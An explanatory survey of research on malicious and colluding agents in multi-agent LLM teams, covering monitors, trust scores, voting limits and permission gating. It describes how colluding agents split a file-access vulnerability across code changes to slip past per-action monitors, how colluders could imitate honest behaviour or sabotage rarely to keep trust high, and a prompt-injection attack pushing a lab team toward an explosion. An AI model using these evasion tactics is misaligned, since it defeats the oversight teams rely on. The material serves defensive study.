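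Colluding agents each wrote part of a vulnerability, whereas a lone attacker had to write all of it. In one attack, the first agent moves the code that opens files into a new function. It leaves out the check that keeps users away from private files and adds a comment saying that whoever calls the function will do the check. The other agent then calls the function without doing it. Neither change is dangerous alone, but together they let an outsider read private files. The agents coordinated only through comments and notes in the code.

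The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in 50 runs for each combination, with GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Defence | One malicious agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action separately | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also knows the agent's earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that summarises all outside content | 48% | 24% |

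The monitor reduced a lone attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points but had no measurable effect on colluders. With 50 runs, the interval for the effect on colluders extends 14 points either way, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. None of the other defences measurably reduced collusion.

According to Hagag and colleagues, the failure occurs because each colluder's actions look innocent in isolation. This also explains the guardian's result, since the guardian keeps a separate history for each agent and never compares the two changes that make up the attack. A reviewer that examines the combined code after all the changes might do better, but Hagag and colleagues didn't test one.

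The monitor is still worth having. Without any defence, an attacker does best with one agent and succeeds 72 per cent of the time. With the monitor, the attacker does better with two agents than with one, but succeeds only 30 per cent of the time and has to get both agents admitted. The monitor blocked at least one harmless action in 28 per cent of the tasks without an attack, but the honest agents found another way and completed about as many tasks as they did without the monitor.

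These attacks followed fixed scripts. An attacker who adapted to the monitor would probably do better, as Hagag and colleagues point out.

ORBIT also includes a very simple defence against collusion, an instruction to act independently, not share secret information, and report anyone who tries to set up a side channel. The instruction is used in the tasks taken from COLOSSEUM. In the ticket task, colluders had no advantage for it to remove. They made up three quarters of the agents but earned no more than the honest agents even without a defence. When a central agent connected the others, the colluders earned 6.1 points less on average than the honest agents. With a defensive instruction, they earned 0.4 points more, and the confidence intervals overlap. Colluders showed no stable advantage with newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either.

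This doesn't contradict the findings of Nakamura and colleagues, because Hagag and colleagues define coalition advantage differently. They subtract the honest agents' average reward from the colluders', so the figure depends on which jobs suit which agents. In the paperwork example, the colluders earn an average of 7.5 points and the others 1.5, which gives an advantage of 6, while the regret-based figure is 2.

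A more basic weakness of an instruction not to collude is that a team that admits strangers can add it only to its own agents' instructions. In the purchasing team's case, the customs agent's owner decides what that agent's instructions contain. The team could send the request as an ordinary message, but a malicious agent would ignore it. The part about reporting side channels could still help honest members that a colluder tries to recruit.

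### Looking for agents that support each other

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, look for colluders in the pattern of who supports and who attacks whom. They tested three strategies on teams of five agents, two of them malicious, that answered questions or wrote code together:

- **False consensus:** the colluders keep endorsing each other's wrong answer and question anyone who disagrees.
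- **Targeted suppression:** they attack the credibility of one honest agent, whether or not it is right.
- **Group exclusion:** they reject everything that comes from outside their group.

For comparison, two malicious agents also worked separately, either confidently stating false facts or behaving disruptively. Averaged over five sets of tasks, coordinated attacks misled the team in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, and separate attacks did so in 27 to 47 per cent. The best coordinated attack beat the best separate one by 7 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this difference may come from what the attackers said rather than from their coordination.

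GroupGuard responds in three stages. First, an auditing agent labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information, and draws a network of who directs what at whom. It looks for tight groups in the network and gives each one a suspicion score. For false consensus, the score is

α · loyalty + (1 − α) · aggression,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Loyalty is the average strength of support from one member of the group to another:

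loyalty = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (*m*(*m* − 1)),

where *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of *i*'s support for *j* and *m* is the number of members. Aggression is the average strength of their attacks on outsiders who disagree. For group exclusion, the system replaces aggression with the share of outsiders that the group has attacked.

GroupGuard then gives agents with high scores multiple-choice questions designed to expose malicious agents. It selects these questions in a simulation with known attackers, looking for those that malicious and honest agents answer most differently. If an agent fails this test, GroupGuard cuts its outgoing connections so it can no longer send messages to the others.

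GroupGuard's average detection accuracy was between 71 and 88 per cent, depending on the attack and the model. In one setting with false consensus, cutting off the flagged agents brought the team's accuracy back to 94.2 per cent, close to its original level. GroupGuard was hardly more accurate than G-Safeguard, an earlier system that also analyses the network, with average differences ranging from 0.9 percentage points worse to 2.4 better. Its main advantage over G-Safeguard is that it doesn't need labelled training examples.

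The accuracy figures can look better than they are because three of the five agents were honest. If accuracy is the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that never flags anyone would score 60 per cent. In one test with false consensus, the network analysis alone reached 63.4 per cent, and adding the trick questions raised this to 83.2 per cent. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed colluders from honest agents wrongly flagged.

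The network analysis probably works poorly because honest agents produce similar patterns. If two members know the right answer and the other three are wrong, the two will support each other and challenge everyone else. The trick questions help to tell such a pair from colluders, but a malicious agent that recognises the test can choose the harmless option.

The colluders in these experiments coordinated only through the public conversation. If the customs and insurance agents could talk privately, they wouldn't need to praise each other in front of the team. They could agree on an answer beforehand, present it in different words and occasionally disagree about something unimportant. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that colluders who imitate honest behaviour might evade the network analysis.

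### Why votes fail when newcomers arrive together

Teams often rely on votes to settle doubtful cases, as DynaTrust does with its juries. This works if most voters are honest, which seems a safe assumption when only one newcomer in 100 is malicious. If three newcomers join and each is malicious independently of the others, the chance that at least two of them are malicious is

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

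or about three in 10,000. But if all three belong to the same owner and one owner in 100 is malicious, the chance is one in 100, more than 30 times as high. In that case all three are malicious together.

Now suppose that three of a team's ten members collude. A jury of three has a colluding majority if it contains at least two of them. Of the 120 possible juries, 21 contain exactly two colluders and one contains all three, so the chance is 22/120, or about 18 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of colluders and for a jury of five:

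| Colluders among ten agents | Majority on a random jury of three | Majority on a random jury of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 8% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |

Larger juries help as long as the colluders are a clear minority. With three colluders, a jury of seven would always have an honest majority. But a colluding group can keep trying until it wins a vote. If it sends ten harmful messages and the team draws a new jury of three for each, the chance that at least one jury has a colluding majority is 1 − (98/120)<sup>10</sup>, or about 87 per cent. The team would need to penalise blocked attempts heavily enough to stop the group before it wins a vote.

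Random selection also gives up expertise, since most members of the purchasing team know nothing about tariff codes. But if the team chooses jurors who understand the subject, the colluders may be impossible to outvote. Suppose four of the ten agents specialise in customs, including all three colluders. Any jury of three drawn from these specialists has at least two colluders, so the colluders control every jury on customs questions even though they make up only 30 per cent of the team.

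Collusion can easily happen when a team recruits for a skill it lacks, because all its specialists in that skill are then newcomers. If the team finds all of them through one agent's recommendations, they may well have the same owner. The team could limit each owner to one vote, if it can identify the owners.

A classical result gives a stricter limit for teams whose members have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease considered *n* participants, up to *f* of whom may lie and tell different things to different people. The honest participants can be sure of agreeing only if

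*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Three participants can't cope with one liar. Suppose the customs agent tells the freight agent "approve", but the negotiation agent reports that the customs agent told it "reject". The freight agent can't tell whether the customs agent gave two different answers or the negotiation agent is misreporting what it heard. The same problem arises in any larger team that can be divided into three groups of at most *f* members, because everyone in one group might be lying.

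A team of ten can therefore tolerate three colluders, but the five-member teams in the GroupGuard experiments would have needed at least seven members to tolerate two. The purchasing team also has five members after admitting the customs and insurance agents. It can tolerate one liar, so two lying agents from the same owner would exceed its limit.

The guarantee also holds only if messages arrive unaltered, recipients know who sent them and can tell when one is missing, and honest participants follow the agreed procedure exactly. Digital signatures relax the limit, because an agent can then prove what another agent told it, but a majority vote still needs more honest voters than colluders.

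Teams of language-model agents may violate these assumptions. An owner who can easily register new identities can increase *f* at will. Honest agents may also fail to follow the procedure if a persistent teammate talks them out of a correct answer. Hagag and colleagues warn more generally that guarantees built on fixed message formats may not hold for agents that communicate in free-form language.

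Even if all the assumptions hold, the result guarantees only that the honest agents agree with each other. The comparison, negotiation and freight agents could all follow the procedure and still accept the same false tariff code.

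## What teams do once they suspect a member

Correctly suspecting a member helps a team little unless the team then does something useful about it. Suppose the freight agent notices that the customs agent objects to every shipping plan, and starts to suspect it of stalling. DynaTrust isolates an agent automatically once its trust score falls too low. In a team without such a rule, the members have to decide whether to outvote the suspect, work around it, expel it or carry on as before.

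### TASMAN: a party that wants no deal

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, built TASMAN, a series of 20 negotiations among the same five parties. In one game, a delivery company wants permits for small freight hubs and negotiates with the city's transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They must settle five issues with four options each, which gives 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a private minimum, which it receives if there is no deal. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and the others vote and give public reasons. The game ends when a deal gets four of the five votes, including the proposer's own, or after 15 rounds without agreement.

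The aviation board secretly wants that outcome. Its instructions advise it to stay plausible, for example by voting with the majority when its vote makes no difference. The four honest parties want a deal but differ in how readily they compromise. "General" agents accept any deal that clears their minimum and gives them one or two of their favourite options. Hard bargainers hold out for more until they believe the others can concede nothing more. The main version has two hard bargainers, and another version, with different private scores, has one.

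Every game contains at least seven deals that satisfy all four honest parties. A deal can survive one rejection, so the saboteur can block such a deal only if an honest party also rejects it.

### Three ways to score trust

Each party keeps a private trust score for each of the other four, starting at 0.5. After a game it reads the public transcript and updates the scores. The transcript doesn't carry over to the next game, so these four numbers are all that an agent knows about earlier games. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods of scoring:

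- **The beta score.** The model counts each party's constructive acts, such as an explained compromise, and its inconsistent ones, such as raising a new objection after the others have met the old one. A program then computes the score. Every game with evidence has the same total weight, and older evidence loses 10 per cent of its weight after each game.
- **A fixed rubric.** The model measures how often a party cast one of exactly two votes that sank a deal, how often it rejected deals that most others accepted, how little support its own proposals got, how often they failed by one vote, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. A weighted average of the five is the party's obstruction score.
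- **The model's own criteria.** The model marks each party from 0 to 1 on whatever grounds it chooses. Gemini and Grok put about three quarters of the weight on consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none on obstruction.

With the rubric and the model's own criteria, the update is

new trust = 0.7 · old trust + 0.3 · *z*,

where *z* is the mark for the latest game (1 minus the obstruction score under the rubric). A party that gets 0.2 in every game drops from 0.5 to 0.41 after one game and to 0.25 after five.

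### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count a detection when an honest party trusts the saboteur less than anyone else. A random ranking would do this 25 per cent of the time. By the fifth game, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast detected the saboteur in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments with every method. The table gives detection rates for the version with two hard bargainers. The ranges cover agents with and without instructions on how to use the trust scores. The two columns after the model's name show how the models negotiated without trust scores.

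| Model | Games with a deal | Deals below some party's minimum | Detection: beta score | Detection: rubric | Detection: own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 0% | 90–95% | 74–77% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 90–95% | 96–97% | 75–89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% | 93–97% | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 98% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
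| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 74–82% | 90–94% | 93–97% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 88–91% | 54–67% | 48–57% |

(Sarker and colleagues give one range for the beta score that covers both Gemini and the reasoning Grok.)

No method is best for every model. The beta score did worse than both alternatives with the non-reasoning Grok, although Sarker and colleagues call it reliable in all conditions.

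With the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the saboteur in 10 to 11 per cent of comparisons. Hard bargainers are the most likely to be misjudged this way. If a hard bargainer and the saboteur cast the two votes that block a deal, they receive equal blame under the rubric because it records votes but not motives. The instructions for the beta score tell the model not to penalise anyone just for being firm or rejecting a deal.

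### The trust-agreement gap

Recognising the saboteur helped the negotiations surprisingly little. The next table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal, with ranges covering the three scoring methods. "Instructions" means guidance on how to use trust when proposing and voting.

| Model and number of hard bargainers | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
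|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two | 47.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 45.0–50.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini, one | 36.5 | 43.0–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 | 33.5 |
| Grok, two | 41.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok, one | 45.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 58.0–68.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never produced a statistically clear improvement. With instructions, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent. Gemini, which was better than Grok at spotting the saboteur by its own criteria, gained at most 16 points. DeepSeek and the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini reached a deal in more than 92 per cent of games whatever trust information they received, so they had little room to improve.

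Most failures were near misses, in which an honest party proposed a deal that satisfied all the honest parties, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. In the version with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that the saboteur's certain "no" made its own vote decisive.

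The purchasing team could easily make the same mistake. If four of its five agents must approve a shipping plan and the customs agent never will, the negotiation agent can no longer reject an acceptable plan in the hope of a slightly better one. It may know that the customs agent is stalling and still vote as if the other three agents could approve the plan without its vote.

Sarker and colleagues call the lost agreements the trust-agreement gap. Keep the model and its trust scores fixed, and let α(*I*) be the probability of a deal when the agents receive the instruction *I* on using those scores. Then

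gap = sup<sub>*I*′</sub> α(*I*′) − α(*I*),

where the first term is the highest probability that any instruction *I*′ could achieve. Nobody can try every instruction, but any one that does better than *I* shows that the gap is at least that large.

Sarker and colleagues found such a lower bound by taking the scores that Grok had formed without instructions and giving them to Grok agents that had instructions. With beta scores and one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose from 35.5 to 66.0 per cent. The gap was therefore at least 30.5 points, and better use of the same scores would have led to agreement in 47 per cent of the failed games. The bound was 28.0 points for the rubric and 16.5 for the model's own criteria. With two hard bargainers it was 3.5 to 8.0 points and could be zero.

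The figure of 30.5 partly reflects a low starting point, because Grok reached a deal in only 45.5 per cent of these games without scores. The instructions also nearly state the solution, since they tell agents to count votes, treat an obstructive party's vote as lost and satisfy everyone else. Even with random scores, Grok reached a deal 10 points more often than without scores, although this difference could be due to chance. Its own criteria added another 13 points, so the content of the scores mattered.

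### A kitchen with no time to reflect

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested teams that have no break between games to review their members. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, have 180 seconds to serve as many onion and tomato soups as possible in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. One agent fetches onions, another fetches tomatoes, a third chops and fills the pots, and the fourth cooks and serves. They can chat, but the game keeps running while they do.

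In three quarters of the games, the agent that fetches tomatoes is misaligned in one of three ways:

- **The Reneger** promises one task in the chat and does another.
- **The Misallocator** does its own job but keeps taking over other agents' work as well.
- **The Disruptor** keeps to its job and its word but leaves ingredients on tables where they are inconvenient to collect.

Each culprit misbehaves about 30 per cent of the time. There were 720 games, with 30 for each combination of three kitchen layouts, four conditions (including a healthy team) and two sets of monitoring instructions. The other agents couldn't expel the culprit or change its behaviour, so they could recover only by reorganising their own work.

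Heo and colleagues divide a team's response into detection, correction and calibration. Agents took longest to detect the Disruptor, first remarking on a problem after about 77 of a maximum of 250 actions, compared with 47 for the Reneger and 42 for the Misallocator. An agent can notice a broken promise by comparing one message with one action, but the Disruptor's effect shows only in the kitchen's overall progress. Healthy teams served an average of 7.4 soups, compared with 6.0 for teams with a Reneger, 6.3 with a Misallocator and 4.7 with a Disruptor. The Disruptor again took the longest to detect and did the most damage when the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

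### Naming the culprit and the fault

At the correction stage, Heo and colleagues checked whether a single message named the culprit, described what was wrong and told the culprit what to do. The table shows the share of games with at least one such message, and the average number of soups in those games. The messages get fuller from left to right, and a game counted in one column also counts in every column to the left.

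| Misaligned agent | Named the culprit | Also described the fault | Also gave an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% (5.9 soups) | 61% (6.4) | 12% (8.7) |
| Misallocator | 88% (6.2) | 54% (6.4) | 20% (6.7) |
| Disruptor | 97% (4.7) | 31% (5.0) | 13% (5.5) |

The high figures for naming the culprit may overstate how much the teams understood. A message counts if it directs a correction at the misaligned agent, which was responsible for tomatoes. A cook's request to that agent for missing tomatoes would count even if the cook suspected nothing.

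Judging by the averages, teams that named the Reneger but never described the fault in the same message served about 4.8 soups, while teams that did both served 6.4. The fuller message helps because the other agents can act on it. If a cook says that the tomatoes are already in the pot and that it will serve, the others learn the true state of the kitchen and what that cook will do next. In nearly half of the correction messages about the Reneger, the speakers changed their own plans and left the Reneger alone.

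In 64 of 90 games with a Disruptor, an agent made the same request at least twice without adding any information. The agent could see, for example, that chopped tomatoes were missing, but not that somebody had left them on a distant table several steps earlier.

This evidence is only a correlation, and teams that were already doing well may have had a clearer view of what was wrong. Teams with the fullest messages about the Reneger made 8.7 soups, more than healthy teams did, but that figure comes from only about 11 games.

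In the calibration test, which is closer to an experiment, Heo and colleagues gave some teams a stronger instruction to name the culprit, the fault and the remedy whenever progress was poor. Teams with a Disruptor improved from 2.7 to 4.8 soups and teams with a Misallocator from 5.0 to 6.5, but teams with a Reneger hardly changed. Healthy teams fell from 8.0 to 5.0 soups because their members mistook ordinary delays for misconduct, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. The benefit for teams with a Disruptor is uncertain because their score without the stronger instruction, 2.7, is well below the 4.7 reported elsewhere for the same condition.

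### A newcomer met only once

The agents in TASMAN could study a whole transcript before judging anyone. They usually identified the right party but didn't work out what this meant for their own votes. The cooking agents had to respond during the task, and they often complained to the right agent without knowing what it had done wrong.

If the purchasing team hires the customs agent for a single order, TASMAN's scores can't help. All parties start at 0.5, so the scores contain no information in the first game. After one game, the beta score lies between 1/3 and 2/3, however the party behaved. The customs agent leaves before its score becomes informative, and if it returns under a new identity, it starts at 0.5 again. The team could review the agent after every shipment within a longer job, but nobody seems to have tested such short intervals.

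The advice about votes doesn't depend on past games, so the team can make sure from the start that the other members can approve a plan without the newcomer's vote. This protects the team if the newcomer stalls, but not if it supplies a false tariff code.

Sarker and colleagues also varied the starting trust score, using Grok with its own criteria. Agents that began with a trust of 0.1 in everyone identified the saboteur 14 percentage points more often than agents that began at 0.9, and the agreement rates did not clearly differ. This mildly supports giving newcomers a low starting score, although in the experiment all parties started low, and none could lose its place because of its score.

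The kitchen is more like a single encounter, since the cooks have no history and only three minutes. But the cooks can see everything the others do, whereas the purchasing team can only compare what the customs agent promises with what it delivers. The team might therefore catch a Reneger, but a Disruptor would be even harder to find than in the kitchen.

### The price of general suspicion

The results for healthy teams suggest a rough calculation. The stronger instruction cost a healthy kitchen 3.0 soups and gained 2.1 in a kitchen with a Disruptor, the case where it helped most. If *p* is the share of teams with a Disruptor and the rest are healthy, the instruction pays only if

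2.1*p* > 3.0(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be above 59 per cent.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, found a similar drawback in chess. Four agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed and voted on each move against a chess program. Without an imposter, their median final advantage was 198 centipawns, or about two pawns. A warning that one of them might be an imposter reduced it to 46.5, although all four were honest. The agents treated the possibility as a certainty, and some even accused themselves. But against the most effective imposter, the warning turned a median disadvantage of 284.5 into an advantage of 145. If these medians are treated as averages, the warning improves the average result when more than about 26 per cent of teams contain such an imposter.

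If only one newcomer in 100 is malicious, the purchasing team would be worse off putting everyone on alert in either setting. It would do better to look closely at one agent once it has a specific reason to suspect that agent.

### Excluding an honest dissenter

A team can also act against the wrong member. In TASMAN, honest parties were less willing to accept a deal from a proposer they distrusted, even if the deal met their minimum. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27 to 30 per cent of its votes on distrusted proposers concerned the saboteur, and most of the others concerned honest hard bargainers. A reasonable offer could therefore fail because its proposer often rejected deals.

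The judge's temperament also affects how much it trusts a member. When Grok used its own criteria with instructions, its hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust of 0.56 and its general agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often interpreted steady refusal as reliability, while the general agents interpreted it as unwillingness to cooperate. The beta score and the rubric largely removed this difference.

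In the kitchen, agents could suspect whichever teammate was closest to the problem. In a small pilot, Heo and colleagues moved the Disruptor to one of the two later jobs. Its teammates then needed 118 or 138 actions to identify it, compared with 72 to 77 when it fetched ingredients, probably because they blamed the honest agents who supplied it.

Le Mercier and colleagues saw warned chess teams accuse a weak but honest player. Teams also lost correct dissent when nobody accused the dissenters. Among agents that had recommended the best move against the majority, 31 per cent normally gave in at the vote. That rose to 85 per cent when an outside detector correctly reported that none of their teammates looked suspicious. Many agents took this report as proof that their teammates were good at chess. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes how a team can lose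 a correct objection, either because the dissenter keeps quiet or because it speaks up and the others stick to what they have already said.

Labels alone can also divide a team. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents vote repeatedly on whom to remove, with no right answer and no reward for taking sides. When the agents could see which model family each belonged to, they split into camps by family. They also split by label when the labels were false or were only the names of colours, but the camps disappeared when the labels were removed. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing such labels only to the program that coordinates the team. Tagging the customs agent as "external" might have the same effect, although they didn't test a tag like that.

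The chess experiment had its best results when a small separate model, rather than the players, decided whom to remove. The model read the discussion and silently removed any agent it judged more likely than not to be an imposter. It removed the imposter in 89 per cent of games, after an average of seven moves, and expelled one honest agent across all the games. The median result was an advantage of 262 centipawns, about as good as for a team without an imposter. But the detector was trained on thousands of labelled examples of chess imposters, and the purchasing team has nothing similar for customs agents. The results with and without the detector also aren't fully comparable, because in the unprotected games the imposter could be a different agent on each move.

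An agent's false claims can keep misleading a team after the agent is expelled. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a group had to reconstruct the facts of a story from its members' testimony. When one member gave false testimony and then left, a majority found the truth 47 percentage points less often than when the same member left without saying anything useful. The others kept repeating the false account, and about 70 per cent of those who mentioned it also believed it. Nobody had told them it was false, whereas a team would presumably tell its members after an expulsion. If the purchasing team expels the customs agent, it should also have a broker recheck every tariff code the agent supplied, including those that other members have copied into their own records.

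## Limiting what an admitted agent may do

Cleaning up after an expelled agent is much easier if the agent had few rights. The purchasing team can admit the customs agent with few rights and widen them as evidence accumulates, instead of either rejecting it or making it a full member. The team then has to decide how much to expand the agent's rights as trust in it grows, because agents tend to tell a trusted colleague more than the colleague needs to know.

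### Trusted colleagues learn too much

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency. In each conversation, one agent held sensitive information and another needed some of it. For example, a project manager planning a budget needs the total payroll, but the agent with the data may also share every employee's name and salary.

Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They used 19 scenarios set in companies, on deep-sea expeditions and in a Mars colony, with four models and three frameworks for running agents. This produced 1,488 conversations, or about four for each combination. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final answer contained more than the task required. The table gives this rate in per cent for one of the frameworks, AgentScope:

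| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, none | 5 | 34 | 41 |
| Qwen, none | 13 | 37 | 56 |
| DeepSeek, none | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21 | 30 | 39 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10 | 33 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 5 | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 15 | 25 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9 | 24 | 36 |

Xu and colleagues report that more trust makes agents better at working together but also makes them leak more, which they call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. They say task success rose along with over-exposure, but the evidence for this is poor. The success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the graph they cite shows over-exposure.

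The increase in leaks is also partly a result of the experiment's design, because a higher trust setting loosened the checks on disclosure and allowed more detailed answers. Some of the leaks may have been sensible. In one scenario, a gold warehouse catches fire, and the manager, who must keep its password secret, can't move the gold alone. With DeepSeek and GPT, the manager never told an employee the password at a trust setting of 0.1 and always did at 0.5 and 0.9. The experiment counted each disclosure as over-exposure.

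Both defences helped at high trust. The first splits a secret among several agents, so nobody can obtain it from one agent alone. The second adds a guardian agent that checks messages against a policy before they go out. Splitting secrets reduced DeepSeek's sensitivity to trust (the variance of its over-exposure rate across the three levels) by 80 per cent, but partly because DeepSeek leaked more at low trust than it did without the defence. Even with a defence, more than a third of high-trust conversations revealed too much.

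Urgent or unexpected requests led to over-exposure in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for open attempts at impersonation. The customs agent might therefore learn more by reporting that a shipment is stuck at the port than by pretending to be someone else. The freight agent can't leak the negotiated prices if it doesn't have them, so the team should restrict its own agents' access too.

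### Trust-Gated Capability Control

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, claim to resolve the paradox by tying each permission to a score that an agent can't raise just by being agreeable. Their system keeps five trust scores for each agent, from the bottom layer up:

1. **Epistemic:** whether its claims are correct and its confidence is justified.
2. **Behavioural:** whether it cooperates.
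3. **Role:** whether it keeps to its assigned job.
4. **Social:** whether it is accountable to the other agents.
5. **Institutional:** whether it follows the rules that govern the team.

Each layer has its own check, and its score *T* is a version of the beta score in which old results fade and a failure counts ω times as much as a pass. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, its score settles at

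*T*\* = ρ/(ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With reliability ρ = 0.9 and failures weighted three times as heavily as passes (ω = 3), trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If reliability falls to 0.3, trust settles at about 0.13.

A weak layer also lowers the scores above it. The effective score of layer *l* is

*E*<sub>*l*</sub> = *T*<sub>*l*</sub> · Π<sub>*k*</sub> (1 − *C*<sub>*lk*</sub>(1 − *T*<sub>*k*</sub>)),

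where the product runs over all layers *k* below *l*, and *C*<sub>*lk*</sub>, between 0 and 1, is how strongly layer *l* depends on layer *k*. Suppose the customs agent is very cooperative (0.9) but often wrong (0.2). If the dependence is 0.5, its effective behavioural score is 0.9 · (1 − 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.54.

The system combines the five effective scores into one:

Φ = (Σ<sub>*l*</sub> α<sub>*l*</sub>*E*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>,

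where the weights α<sub>*l*</sub> add up to 1 and *p* is negative. A negative power makes small scores dominate the sum. If *j* is the weakest layer, the sum is at least α<sub>*j*</sub>*E*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>, because no term is negative. Raising both sides to the power 1/*p* reverses the inequality, so

Φ ≤ α<sub>*j*</sub><sup>1/*p*</sup>*E*<sub>*j*</sub>.

With five equal weights and *p* = −4, the factor in front of *E*<sub>*j*</sub> is 0.2<sup>−1/4</sup>, or about 1.5. If the bottom layer scores 0.2, the combined score can't exceed about 0.30, even if the other four are perfect. An ordinary average would be 0.84.

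An agent keeps a permission only while its combined score is at or above the threshold for that permission. The team can also set minimum scores for particular layers. The system checks these scores at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as one falls too low. In the example, the agent would lose every permission whose threshold is above 0.30, however cooperative it seemed.

### Does this resolve the paradox?

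The proof assumes that at least one layer's check detects the compromise. If the customs agent falsifies codes for a single importer and no check covers that importer, all five scores stay high. Two colluding agents that pass every check also keep their rights.

Rare sabotage is a problem even if the checks catch all of it. An agent that falsifies one declaration in 100 and does everything else correctly settles at 0.99/(0.99 + 0.03), or 0.97. An honest agent that makes mistakes in one job out of ten settles at 0.75 and would lose its rights first.

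The limit of 0.30 also depends on the weights, which change during the work as the system gives more weight to the layers to which it attributes recent failures. If those failures came from other layers and the bottom layer's weight fell to 0.01, the limit would rise to 0.63. Suppose the other layers score 0.95 and depend on the bottom layer with a strength of 0.5. The combined score would then be 0.50 instead of 0.30, and the agent would keep a permission with a threshold of 0.4. The learning rate in one of the proofs is too low for such a large shift within 200 steps, but a system that reacted faster to failures would allow it. The team can prevent this by also setting a minimum score for the bottom layer.

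The evidence is a numerical simulation of one agent, with random draws in place of a language model. The agent passed about 90 per cent of the checks on every layer until step 80, when its reliability on the bottom layer fell to 30 per cent. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later. Nipu and colleagues also tested their bounds on 20,000 random inputs and found no violations, but a correct proof already guarantees that there are none.

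The paper doesn't report how often honest agents lost their rights, and such losses might be common. If the upper layers depend fully on the bottom one and all weights are equal, an honest agent with 90 per cent reliability has a combined score of about 0.58 with the simulation's settings, just above the threshold of 0.55. An honest agent will now and then fail two checks in a row on the bottom layer, which would lower its score to about 0.53. The simulation's fast response may therefore be partly due to a threshold very close to an honest agent's normal score.

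*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues that no score should make up for a failed mandatory check. It compares two rules for deciding whether a coding agent may write to a file. The first adds up weighted warning signs and blocks the action if the total is too high. With example weights and a threshold fixed beforehand, it let through 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked. The second blocks the action if any mandatory check fails. On new cases written by a model that didn't know the rules, the second rule still let through 35 of 79 actions it should have blocked, because it had no check for those faults.

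Trust-Gated Capability Control also addresses a somewhat different problem from the original paradox. Xu and colleagues studied honest agents that disclosed too much to an agent they trusted, whereas this system withdraws permissions from an agent that misbehaves. Nobody has tested whether the system would reduce unnecessary disclosure.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards can also make honest agents less useful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with OpenAI models from 2024, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. Soon after work began, an attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the team cause an explosion. Agents that believed the message often passed it on in their own words.

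The researchers tried two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. Safety instructions told all agents to watch out for suspicious messages. "Vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. In the active versions, agents also learned to warn their colleagues. A separate test measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. These are the averages over five models:

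| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
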